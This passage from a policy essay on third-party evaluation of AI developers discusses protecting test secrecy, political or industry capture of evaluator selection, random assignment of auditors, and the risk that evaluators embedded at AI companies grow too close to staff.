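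Leaks are a risk for both sides. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Position* that evaluators also have secrets to protect, especially test questions that developers have not seen. If a developer learns the questions, a model may do well or badly for reasons unrelated to its ability, and nobody can use the test for a re-check. To protect developers' secrets, GovAI recommends supervising evaluators, limiting what they can take away and keeping them apart from unrelated work. The Illinois act lets companies restrict note-taking and require auditors to read material on the premises.

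These precautions deal with most of the risk, but employees may speak less freely to an evaluator under constant supervision. The need for secrecy justifies controlling where evidence goes much more than it justifies letting the developer choose who sees it, since an evaluator chosen by a fund can read documents in a locked room as securely as one the developer already knows.

### Political capture

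If developers don't choose their evaluators, someone else must. A government could choose lenient evaluators if it wanted a powerful model for its armed forces, or hostile ones if it was feuding with the company. Kalkar and colleagues think it may be wise to shield the oversight body from political shifts and government salary caps, and mention the nonprofit that accredits American engineering degrees as a model. But an industry can capture a private body too. California's working groups on standards must include engineers from competing AI companies, who know the subject but also have an interest in easy standards.

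If evaluators are assigned at random, politicians or companies might still influence who is on the approved list, but they couldn't choose who handles a particular close call. Gujarat's trial doesn't show how long such a system would stay free of corruption, since it lasted only two years and researchers ran the assignments. Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers who did the re-checks might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors.

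### When embedding brings people closer

Secure access could make evaluators less dependent on developers' goodwill while bringing them closer to developers' staff. GovAI wants evaluators to work inside developers continuously, because AI systems change quickly and short visits miss things. But people who share an office for years tend to become friends. Kalkar and colleagues cite researchers who already see "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' staff, and worry that shared ideas about risk will weaken scrutiny. They also fear that embedding evaluators will make evaluation on the developers' terms seem normal.

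New York's teachers were lenient near the pass mark even when they had nothing to lose, so a legal guarantee of access might not reduce this kind of leniency. None of the laws in the table deals directly with friendship. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that evaluators step aside if they or their immediate family own shares in the company, but extending that rule to evaluators who know people there would exclude much of the field.

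New York nearly eliminated its problem by sending exams to teachers at other schools. AI evaluators could similarly separate the people who gather evidence from those who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. An embedded team would interview staff, run tests and write up its findings, and colleagues who had never worked at the company would make the decision. Those colleagues would miss some of the context, and the embedded team could still slant its account. But the people deciding close cases would not have to keep working alongside the developer's staff.
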